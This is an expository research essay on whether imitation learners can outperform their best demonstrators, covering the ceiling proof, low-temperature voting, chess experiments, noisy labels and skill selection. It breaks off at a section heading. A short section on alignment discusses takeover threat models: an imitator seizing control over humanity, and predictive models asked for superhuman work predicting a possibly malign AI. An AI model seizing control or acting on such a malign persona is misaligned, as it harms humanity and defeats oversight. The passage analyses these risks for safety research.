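# Can imitation learning exceed its best demonstrator by modeling demonstrator reliability?

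## What it means to exceed the best demonstrator, and why imitation seems unable to

Imitation learning trains a system to act, or answer questions, from a record of what demonstrators did in similar circumstances. The demonstrators are usually people, but they can be programs. The system gets no score for how well an action turned out. It learns to predict what a demonstrator would do next, and then does that. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. Large language models are first trained this way, by predicting the next word of text that people wrote.

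Chess is a clean example because ratings measure how well people play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took about a billion human games from the public database of Lichess, a free chess server, and kept only games by players below a chosen rating. They made three versions of the data, with cutoffs of 1000, 1300 and 1500. For scale, the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting plays at about 1550. On each version, they trained a mid-sized neural network to predict the next character of the game record. They did not give the network the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The record included each game's result, but only as more text to predict.

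Can a network trained only on players rated under 1000 play above that rating? Researchers in the field usually answer that it should not be expected to. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call this a common point of confusion and reply that the learner "is not in general intended to outperform the expert". The exceptions they list add another mechanism to imitation.

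It matters what counts as imitation. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, includes training on answers composed by paid writers, since the target is still what a person would produce. He excludes self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from who won, and regards models trained on people's ratings of their outputs as no longer purely imitative. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (OpenAI, 2026; Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). But developers now follow a language model's initial imitation training with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their effects (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*), so a result like this does not settle what imitation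 can do alone.

### The criterion

Write $x$ for a situation, such as a chess position, and $y$ for an action. There are $k$ demonstrators, and demonstrator $i$ has the policy $f_i(y|x)$. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good action $y$ is in situation $x$. In chess it can be the chance of winning after the move, as a strong engine estimates it. The learner never trains on this number; the experimenter uses it afterwards to compare players. The average reward of a policy $f$ is

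$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$, the test distribution, fixes how often each situation comes up in the examination. If $\hat f$ is the imitator, it exceeds its best demonstrator when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, keep the definition.

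"Transcendence," or exceeding the best demonstrator, is a lower bar than the name suggests because it depends on who is in the data. A chess network trained on players rated under 1000 transcends them if it beats them all, but it would still lose badly to a master. The result also depends on the test, since a different mix of positions can change both who the best demonstrator is and whether the imitator surpasses them. Measuring transcendence also requires knowing the right answers, and Cunningham observes that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth. If the demonstrators wrote those labels, they are right by definition, and an imitator that had become more accurate than they are would appear to make mistakes.

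### Three claims that go by one name

Suppose a heart specialist answers 90% of heart questions correctly and 50% of skin questions, and a skin specialist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both average 70%. A system that scores 80% in both fields beats both doctors on average, but each doctor still beats it in their own field. Whether the system is better than the best doctor therefore depends on whether we compare overall averages or scores within each field.

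Cunningham makes the difference precise for questions with numerical answers. Let $a$ be the true answer to a question, $\bar a$ the computer's answer and $\hat a_i$ the answer of person $i$. His "strong" standard compares the computer with the person who does best overall:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-\bar a)^2] \;\le\; \min_i\, \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2].$$

His "super-strong" standard picks the best person afresh for each question, which amounts to moving the minimum inside the average:

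$$\mathbb{E}[(a-\bar a)^2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i\, (a-\hat a_i)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side of the super-strong standard is never larger than that of the strong standard, and it becomes tiny with many people, partly because picking the winner after the fact gives credit for luck. If ten people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least one of them will be right 1,023 times in 1,024. A fairer version would require the imitator's expected reward on each question to beat that of every demonstrator on that question. This is still far more demanding than transcendence, because the imitator fails if it can't beat a single specialist on the one topic that specialist knows well. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet the strong standard, but that to meet the super-strong one a system would also need to fill in between what different people know, start from better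 assumptions than people have, or exploit knowledge that people use but can't put into words.

Another claim is that an imitator can produce what no person could. Abreu and colleagues showed a modest version of this in the laboratory. They asked questions that required combining two facts, when no single simulated expert knew both, and a model trained on all the experts answered some of them. The ambitious version would be a proof or an invention beyond any human's reach. The chess result does not support that version, because, as Zhang and colleagues write, removing errors from play offers no evidence that a model can find novel solutions that a human expert could not devise.

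These claims are easy to confuse. The If Anyone Builds It web page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, which accompanies a book warning against superhuman AI, holds that training an AI to predict humans is enough, in principle, for it to surpass us. One of its notes says that recent systems might only be applying human techniques more consistently, more tenaciously or faster, and counts that as a way for students to surpass their teachers. It is one, but greater consistency can raise average performance, and a higher average is only weak evidence that the same training would produce ideas beyond human reach.

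### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Two of its hopes rest on imitation, and they pull in opposite directions.

Some arguments for the safety of imitation learning rely on an imitator being capable while its abilities remain recognizably human. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell from a person. They contrast imitators with systems that developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose using language models only to predict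 what humans would write, and they accept that this limits the models' abilities. The limit is a generous one, set at whatever some group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Past that point, they argue, a request for better work practically guarantees that the model will predict the output of an AI, possibly a malign one, because no human could have written what the user asked for.

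Both arguments allow an imitator to outperform its best demonstrator on average. A chess network that blunders less than the players it learned from has done nothing inhuman, and a model could outscore every contributor to its training data while staying well under the cap that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The arguments would be weakened if an imitator produced something no person could. The post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* argues against this possibility. It claims that, with a careful approach, an imitator's capabilities will not generalize further than its alignment, but concedes that getting a model to generalize as a faithful simulation is hard.

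The other hope is for answers truer than any person's, which a ceiling at the best demonstrator would rule out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people lie and make mistakes, that a faithful imitator repeats both, and that users want to know whether a statement is true rather than whether someone would say it. Bengio and colleagues have since worked out a design in response, which stores most sentences in the training data as reports ("this source asserted X") and has the system infer the truth of X as an unobserved variable. A single fact can then explain what many sources wrote, and the system treats a scientific consensus as a hypothesis that it weighs against direct evidence and may reject.

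The system Bengio and colleagues propose uses the human record but does not aim to reproduce it, so it is not an imitator in the sense that the chess network is. It is still a design, with requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that separates reports from facts. They also treat the idea that facts will usually be the simplest explanation of what people write as an untested premise.

### The ceiling

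For a plain imitator there is a short proof that the criterion is out of reach. It is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose that in each situation a demonstrator drawn at random supplies the action, and that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy at all. Training penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the demonstrator took. On average this penalty is smallest when the learner's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data, so a perfect imitator reproduces the mixture, the average of the demonstrators' action probabilities:

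$$\hat f(y|x) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

Expected reward is a sum over actions of probability times reward. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards:

$$R(\hat f) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i).$$

And an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

A perfect imitator behaves as if it picked a demonstrator at random before every answer and then did what that person would have done. If three players find the best move 60%, 45% and 30% of the time, the imitator finds it 45% of the time. It matches the best demonstrator only when all of them are equally good, and otherwise does worse. More data or a larger model would only bring a learner closer to this average, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and model capacity.

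The same reasoning rules out the more ambitious claims. On any single question, the imitator's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, so it cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator on that question. The imitator also cannot give an answer that no demonstrator would give, because the mixture assigns that answer probability zero.

### What the proof assumes

The argument is airtight, so any escape has to come through its assumptions. There are three.

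- **Every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each input.** This is stricter than the proof needs. If one prolific player supplies 80% of the moves in every kind of position, the imitator's reward is a weighted average, and a weighted average cannot exceed the maximum either. The proof breaks only when the weights change with the question, as they do when lawyers write most of what there is to read about law. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may then be possible, and leave the analysis to others.

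- **The system draws its outputs in the proportions it predicts.** Nothing forces a user to run it that way. Suppose three people guess 90, 100 and 130 for a quantity whose true value is 105. A perfect imitator gives one of those three guesses at random, and its squared error averages about 292. The best guesser's is 25. A system that learned the same three guesses but reported their mean, about 107, would have a squared error of roughly 3. This is how Cunningham can hold that a model beats people simply by removing noise without contradicting the proof: his computer reports the average answer, while the proof concerns a random draw from the average distribution. For chess moves, which have no mean, the counterpart is to favor the most probable move (low-temperature sampling), and with that change the networks trained on players under 1000 and under 1300 reached about 1500.

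- **The test inputs were seen in training.** Minimizing the training penalty fixes the learner's behavior only where there are data. Elsewhere its answers depend on how it generalizes, and that can go either way. The questions about joined facts in Abreu and colleagues lie outside the training data, and there generalization helped. Yet Cunningham also recalls a standard complaint about copying behavior step by step, that small errors carry the system into situations no demonstrator faced, where it does worse and worse. The chess experiment itself breaks this assumption, since after about move 15 nearly every position is new. Zhang and colleagues answer that the network appears to group similar positions together internally, so that what it learned from one carries over to another.

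Every method that might let an imitator exceed its best demonstrator either drops one of these assumptions or uses information that the proof leaves out: who gave which answer, how often people agree, or an outward sign of skill such as a rating. Dropping an assumption removes the guarantee of failure but does not ensure success. For example, if most demonstrators make the same mistake on a question, a system that always gives the most common answer will get it wrong every time, while a plain imitator would occasionally get it right.

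## Choosing the most common action instead of copying the average

An imitator that samples in proportion to its predictions repeats the demonstrators' mistakes about as often as they made them. Someone who wants good answers, and not just typical ones, can lower the same trained model's temperature, written $\tau$, so that it favors the actions to which it assigns the highest probability.

### How a low temperature becomes a vote

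For a situation $x$, the imitator assigns each action $y$ a probability $\hat f(y|x)$. Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\hat f_\tau(y|x) \;=\; \frac{\hat f(y|x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \hat f(y'|x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay as they were. As $\tau$ falls, the exponent grows and the larger probabilities pull away from the smaller ones. In the limit of zero, the most probable action gets everything, and actions that tie for first place share it equally. (Zhang and colleagues write $\exp(\hat f(y|x)/\tau)$ where this formula has the power. The limit is the same, and their proofs need only the limit.)

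If each player in the data finds the best move in a chess position 40% of the time and plays each of twelve worse moves 5% of the time, a plain imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move has weight $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and the twelve others have $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ each, or 0.03 in all, so the imitator plays the best move 84% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it does so 99.7% of the time, far more often than any player in the data.

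Choosing the most common action works as a vote. A perfect imitator reproduces the average of the demonstrators' probabilities for each action, which is also the share of votes that action would be expected to get if every demonstrator cast one. The model needs only the totals, so it doesn't have to infer who played what, or even that there was more than one player. In a plain-language account of their work, Zhang and colleagues describe a novice, Ben, who plays a 1400-rated opponent in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. They all shout suggestions, and Ben plays the loudest one. Any one of them might miss a threat to Ben's queen, but as long as most of them don't miss it at the same time, Ben plays better than anyone in the audience.

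Choosing the most common action is sometimes called a majority vote, though the winning action only needs more votes than any other, not more than half. It can be an action that no single demonstrator favors. Suppose two players each choose the right move 40% of the time and a wrong move 60% of the time, but each favors a different wrong move. An imitator trained on either player alone would be wrong every time if its temperature were lowered to zero. If the data combines equal numbers of moves from both players, the right move has 40% of the votes and each wrong move has 30%, so the vote picks the right move.

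### When the most common action is the right one

Let $y^*$ be the correct action in situation $x$. At a temperature near zero, the imitator chooses it exactly when

$$\hat f(y^*|x) \;>\; \max_{y \neq y^*} \hat f(y|x),$$

that is, when the correct action is more common than any single wrong one. How often people are right matters less here than where their errors go. If the 60% of errors in the chess example put 45% on one tempting move and 5% on each of three others, the best move still has its 40%, but it loses the vote. A moderate temperature does no harm in this position: at 0.5 the best move's share rises slightly, to 43%, because the rare errors lose more than it does. By 0.1 its share has dropped to 24%, and in the limit it is zero.

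In real chess, a vote among weaker players can choose the wrong move. Maia is a family of nine neural networks, each of which predicts human moves at a different rating level. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues show a position where the networks predict that people keep playing a tempting but wrong move, b6, until they reach a rating of about 1500.

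So the method gains in some situations and loses in others, and whether it beats the best demonstrator depends on how common each kind is. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time in every position. In a fraction $s$ of positions, their errors scatter across many moves. In the rest, their errors concentrate on one tempting move, which they play more often than the best one. The zero-temperature imitator then finds the best move in a fraction $s$ of positions, so it beats the players if $s$ is above 40% and does worse than they do if $s$ is below 40%.

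Two results by Zhang and colleagues make this formal. Their Proposition 2 concerns $\hat f_{\max}$, the imitator that always takes the most probable action:

$$R(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i) \iff \text{some } \tau \in (0,1) \text{ has } R(\hat f_{\tau'}) > \max_i R(f_i) \text{ for all } \tau' \le \tau.$$

In words, if the vote beats the best demonstrator, every sufficiently low temperature does too, and the reverse also holds. This is because the probabilities approach those of the vote as the temperature falls. Expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so it approaches the vote's reward. If the vote's reward is strictly above the best demonstrator's, the expected reward is too once the temperature is low enough. The proposition does not establish when the vote beats the best demonstrator.

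Proposition 3 gives a case where it always does. A single demonstrator acts perfectly with probability $1-\rho$, and with probability $\rho$ picks an action uniformly at random from the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of all available actions. When there is one best action, the demonstrator chooses it with probability $1-\rho+\rho/|\mathcal{Y}|$ and chooses each of the others with probability $\rho/|\mathcal{Y}|$. The best action is therefore the most common for any $\rho$ below 1. A player with 30 legal moves who moves at random nine times in ten plays the best move 13% of the time and each wrong move 3% of the time, so the low-temperature imitator plays perfectly.

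The crowd can therefore be one person whom we consult many times. The proposition is strong because it assumes that errors are uniform, and uniform errors can never make a wrong action the most common one.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real players' errors scatter enough for choosing the most common move to work. They used their three chess networks, called ChessFormers, each with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran the networks at temperatures from 1.5 down to 0.001 and had each one play 100 games against Stockfish at each of three strengths. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

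The networks with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, although the paper in one place gives a rating closer to 1450 for the 1000-cap network. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the ceiling proof implies. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the under-1000 network had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish. At each turn, they compared the network's move with 100 moves sampled from it at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

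| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Plays one of its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The average gain is 2.15 percentage points per move (95% confidence interval about ±0.17). Lowering the temperature makes little difference in most positions, but in a few it adds more than five points. In one example, a black rook is pinned against its queen and every move but one loses heavily. At temperature 1 the network sometimes plays the losing moves, and as the temperature falls it increasingly plays the one that saves the position. A game has about 38 turns, and weak players often lose through a single blunder, so a small average gain could plausibly produce a large jump in rating.

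At its best, the network missed Stockfish's first choice in seven positions out of ten. That is more consistent with a player who blunders less than with one who has learned to see further. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that their result is not evidence of new reasoning. The method is unlikely to produce new reasoning because it selects the action that the demonstrators already choose most often. If only one player in fifty sees a brilliant sacrifice, the method discards it along with the blunders.

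### Why the strongest network gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a noisy 2000-rated one. If so, the under-1500 games contained less random error that choosing the most common move could remove.

They checked this by measuring how widely players' choices spread in the same position, using the normalized entropy

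$$H(x) \;=\; -\frac{1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_y f(y|x)\,\log_2 f(y|x),$$

where $f(y|x)$ is the observed frequency of move $y$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. They sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. Average entropy was highest in the under-1000 games, lower in the under-1300 games and lowest in the under-1500 games.

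The order matches the prediction, but the support is weak. Since most middlegame positions never recur in the data, the measurement covers openings, the early middlegame and some endgames, and leaves out most of the positions that decide games between weak players. Entropy is also the wrong measure, because it falls both when stronger players agree on the same mistakes, which would hurt a vote, and when more of them find the best move, which would help it. A direct test would measure how often the most common move in each dataset is better than what that dataset's best players usually do.

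Other chess research offers some support for the diversity explanation. *UniMaia* (2026), which studies a chess model that users steer with written descriptions, also found that lower-rated games were more random and harder to predict. But the difference may be small. When the University of Toronto's CSSLab (2020) introduced Maia, the version trained on 1100-rated players matched such players' moves just over 50% of the time, and the version trained on 1900-rated players matched theirs just over 52% of the time. The lab excluded each game's first ten half-moves to avoid memorized openings, so this comparison covers positions that the entropy measurement mostly missed.

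Another possibility is that the networks hit a limit. All three ChessFormers ended up near 1500, whatever the cap on their data. This would also be expected if a network of this size, reading only the text of the moves, cannot play much better than 1500. Training a larger network on the same games would help tell the two explanations apart.

Maia shows a similar pattern, which prompted the ChessFormer work. Zhang and colleagues report that the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500, and *ChessArena* (2025), a chess test for language models, puts it at about 1600. Anderson and colleagues had already noticed the effect and compared playing this version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. They wrote that every Maia plays above the level it learned from, but Lichess lists the version trained on 1900-rated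 players at 1686 in blitz, a fast form of the game. Training groups 800 points apart produced players perhaps 100 to 200 points apart. The gain seems to vanish as demonstrators get stronger, but a limit on the network would explain Maia's ratings just as well as a loss of diversity would.

A vote does not remove errors that are habits shared by many players at a level. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab notes that this would be impossible if weak play were just good play with random blunders mixed in. Anderson and colleagues say that their committee of 1100-rated players still makes plenty of human-like blunders.

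### Experiments with controlled errors

Nobody controls how errors are distributed in chess, but Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) controlled them in a small demonstration in *Who Said What*, a paper mainly about networks that imitate individual doctors. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known labels. With a set probability, they changed each training label to one of the other nine digits at random, then trained a simple network on 50,000 of the images.

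| Training labels that are wrong | Share of the correct label | Share of each wrong label | Network's error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 8.23% |

A network trained to recognize digits was right more than 90% of the time even though its teacher was wrong 80% of the time. It could do this because the correct label was still the most common one. With ten digits, the correct label remains the most common until the teacher is wrong 90% of the time, when all ten labels become equally common. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rises catastrophically only when the teacher is extremely unreliable.

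The researchers corrupted the labels only once, before training, so each image had only one label. The network has to pool labels across images that look alike. Even when most of the thousands of different sevens are mislabeled, their most common label is still "seven". The same kind of pooling must happen in chess.

*Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) summarizes the usual explanation of how a network can learn the correct labels from noisy data. Each batch of examples nudges the network's parameters. Random wrong labels push the parameters in different directions and mostly cancel out, while correct labels push them in the same direction. The paper cites an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues in which a network stayed over 90% accurate after the researchers added 100 noisy labels for every original one. If those noisy labels are spread evenly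 over ten classes, the correct class gets only 11 labels for every 10 that each wrong class gets. Wrong labels don't cancel out when they consistently accompany some feature of the input, because the network can then learn the errors as a pattern.

It can also fail if training goes on too long. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) mathematically analyzes a two-layer network and finds that it first fits the correctly labeled examples but not the mislabeled ones. Later it memorizes the wrong labels too, and gets worse on new inputs. So part of the student's advantage over a noisy teacher comes from not fitting the teacher's mistakes.

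Abreu and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment with text, using simulated experts and a web of facts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed fraction of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest, in which a random person or place of the same type replaced the correct one. The experts wrote paragraphs stating what they believed, and a small language model, GPT-2, learned to predict the text. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

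Unlike the noisy digit teacher, each of these experts repeats the same false belief every time the subject comes up, so more text from the same expert doesn't help, but more experts do. With five experts, each right 20% of the time and no two sharing a false belief, the true answer gets two or more votes only 26% of the time. Otherwise it is absent or tied. With 100 experts, the true answer gets about 20 votes on average, and a false answer can match that only if about 20 of the other 80 experts happen to share it.

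Abreu and colleagues drew the errors independently, so with enough experts the true answer was bound to be the most common. Their experiment shows that ordinary next-word training can teach a model to choose the most common answer. It does not show that people's errors are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions.

The same arithmetic can make a model look more truthful than it is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines a common test that compares the probability a model gives to a correct answer with the probability it gives to one false answer. Suppose half the training documents are right and the errors in the other half take $N$ equally common forms. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false one $0.5/N$, so it passes the test whenever $N$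 is 2 or more. The paper proposes a fairer measure, the correct answer's share of the probability on all the answers, which is exactly 0.5 for this model. With ten forms of error, the same model would be right almost every time at a low temperature, despite having learned nothing about which sources or answers to trust.

The paper also reports what happens when the false answers are less random. Its experiments trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell from 5 points above the neutral value to 7 points below it when a learnable rule determined which false answer appeared. The correct answer still beat the false one selected by the rule, so a vote would still have chosen it, but by a smaller margin.

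### From single moves to whole answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and temperature normally acts on each token separately, so lowering it may not produce the most common whole answer. This can happen on a small scale with the ChessFormers, which write moves character by character. Suppose 40% of players would play the pawn move e4, 30% the knight move Nf3, and 30% the knight move Nc3. Although e4 is the most common move, 60% of the moves start with N, so a network at zero temperature writes N and ends up with a move that only 30% of players would choose.

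Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that applying low temperature token by token is not equivalent in general to raising the probability of the whole answer to a power. The first favors openings that lead to many moderately likely continuations, while the second favors openings that lead to a few very likely ones. They argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where one bad early step can spoil everything after it.

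Computing the whole-answer version exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, so the program approximates it. It writes a draft, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to both versions. Over many rounds, the drafts move toward answers that are likely as a whole under the model. On mathematics, programming and science questions, this nearly matched, and sometimes beat, the same models after reinforcement learning, with no further training and no answer key. But the tests compared the method with other ways of running or training a model, not with the people who wrote the training text, so they do not establish that the models exceeded their best demonstrator.

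Later work casts doubt on the explanation more than on the gains. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show that programs of this kind do not get close to the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Drawing several answers and keeping the one that scores best on a suitable measure recovers most of the benefit. A model they trained to match the intended distribution came much closer to it, but the improvements were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from extracting answers to which the original model already assigned high probability.

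## Demonstrators who know different things

Choosing the most common action helps when demonstrators make different errors. When demonstrators write mostly about what they know, even an imitator that doesn't model reliability can outperform the best of them.

Take again the heart specialist and the skin specialist, who score 90% in their own field, 50% in the other and 70% overall. Suppose each specialist wrote 90% of the training text on their own field and the other wrote the rest. Asked about hearts, the imitator answers as the heart specialist would nine times in ten, and as the skin specialist would otherwise:

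$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86.$$

The calculation is the same for skin, so the imitator averages 86%, which is 16 points above either doctor. If both doctors write equally about both fields, it scores 70%, the same as either doctor. In general, if each specialist writes a share $s$ of the text on their field, the imitator scores $0.5 + 0.4s$, which exceeds 70% when $s$ is above one half.

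The ceiling proof doesn't apply here because it gave each demonstrator the same weight on every question. The imitator's policy is now

$$\bar f(y|x) = \sum_i g(i|x)\, f_i(y|x),$$

where $g(i|x)$ is the share of the training text on question $x$ that comes from demonstrator $i$. The imitator does not have to work out who wrote what, or who is competent. A question about hearts resembles text that the heart specialist mostly wrote, and that is enough.

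Within each field, the specialist still outscores the imitator, 90% to 86%, so the imitator is better only across fields. This is the easiest way to exceed the best demonstrator, and it gets easier as the test covers more fields. With ten fields and ten such specialists, each specialist averages only 54%, while the imitator still scores 86%.

### Who has to write about what

Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$, in their Theorem 2.1. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be the experts' expected rewards on question $x$. The imitator's reward is $g(a|x)\,r_a(x) + g(b|x)\,r_b(x)$, and the two shares add up to one. Subtracting $r_a(x)$ leaves $g(b|x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))$, so the imitator beats expert $a$ exactly when

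$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(b|x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))\big] > 0.$$

By the same steps, it beats expert $b$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(a|x)\,(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\big] > 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0.$$

In words, the expert who writes more about a question must tend to answer it better. For the two doctors, the product is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ on every question. If both wrote the same amount about every question, the product would be zero.

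The condition is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because adding the inequalities throws information away. Since the shares add up to one, the left-hand side of the theorem equals

$$2\left[R(\bar f) - \frac{R(f_a) + R(f_b)}{2}\right],$$

which is twice the imitator's lead over the *average* expert. The two doctors are equally good overall, so for them beating the average means beating the best. Now suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time in both fields, the other is right 50% of the time in both, and the better one writes 80% of everything. The product is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so the condition holds. The imitator scores 82%, well above the average of 70% but below the better doctor's 90%. To beat the best expert, both of the original inequalities must hold, which requires the weaker expert to be better at something and to write enough about it.

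A low temperature can sometimes make up for experts who write about everything, including what they don't know. In Proposition 4 of Zhang and colleagues, each expert answers perfectly on one set of questions and picks uniformly at random on the rest, and all experts contribute equally on every question. The right answer is therefore the most common one, and a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats every expert as long as the test covers at least two of the sets.

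That stops working if the non-experts share a misconception. Suppose one lawyer and nine laypeople write equal amounts about a point of law, and the laypeople all believe the same myth. The myth fills 90% of the text and wins the vote. The correct answer would win if the lawyer wrote more than nine times as much on the subject as each layperson.

### The selection experiment

Abreu and colleagues call this mechanism skill selection, and they tested it on their fictional facts. The full graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, which they divided into 5,000 clusters of related facts. Each simulated expert knew 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another, and was more accurate on some clusters than on others. When an expert wrote about an entity, each fact went into the paragraph with probability

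$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha),$$

where $s$ is the expert's accuracy on that fact's cluster and $\alpha$ sets how closely experts keep to their expertise. At $\alpha = 0$ they write down everything they believe. At $\alpha = 1$ they write about a cluster only in proportion to their accuracy on it.

The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs for each value of $\alpha$ they tested, from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, although no expert knew more than a tenth of the answers. Accuracy rose consistently with $\alpha$.

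The seemingly narrow range of $\alpha$ covers very different conditions. Take an expert who knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the others. At $\alpha = 1$, this expert writes only true statements. At 0.8, the expert also writes down a fifth of their false beliefs, which outnumber the true ones 99 to 1, so about 95% of the resulting text is false. If a model does well on such text, that is due more to voting than to selection. Voting could work here because the false beliefs were again random. Abreu and colleagues recommend selection for cases where non-experts share misconceptions, but the experiment did not include such cases.

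It also assumed that people write more about what they are good at. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which crowds who chose their own general-knowledge questions gave more accurate answers than crowds with assigned ones. The paper's own experiment, on forecasting, had a different result. In it, 270 online novices each made three forecasts about matters such as the price of gold. Some had no choice of question, and others picked from menus of 5 to 25. People with the larger menus said they knew more about their topics, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

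The study was too small to detect a slight benefit, and choosing a question from a list is a much weaker filter than practicing cardiology for twenty years. Still, people may be better at judging whether they know a fact than whether they can predict an event, so selection probably works better for text about settled facts than for text about the future.

### Answers that no single expert could give

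Selection works only if at least one demonstrator knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues also asked questions like "What award did the screenwriter of this film receive?", where one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The model had to connect the two facts through the screenwriter, whom the question does not name.

Each expert in this experiment knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The training text contained six million single-fact paragraphs. To teach the model the form of a two-step question, the researchers added up to 80,000 two-step statements, each drawing both steps from one expert's cluster. They then tested Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a billion parameters, on about 65,000 questions that crossed from one cluster to another.

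| Training or answering method | Accuracy on questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| All 80,000 two-step statements | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate entity first | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so its errors came from failing to combine them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step statements in training. Rephrasing those statements made no difference.

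This result is stronger in one respect than any that selection can give. Every expert could only guess on these questions, so the model beat each of them on individual questions, not just on average across many topics. This comes closer than anything in the chess or selection experiments to knowledge that no demonstrator had. But both halves of each answer were already in the training text, and the experts could have worked out the answer by talking to one another. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

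### Why a model would combine facts at all

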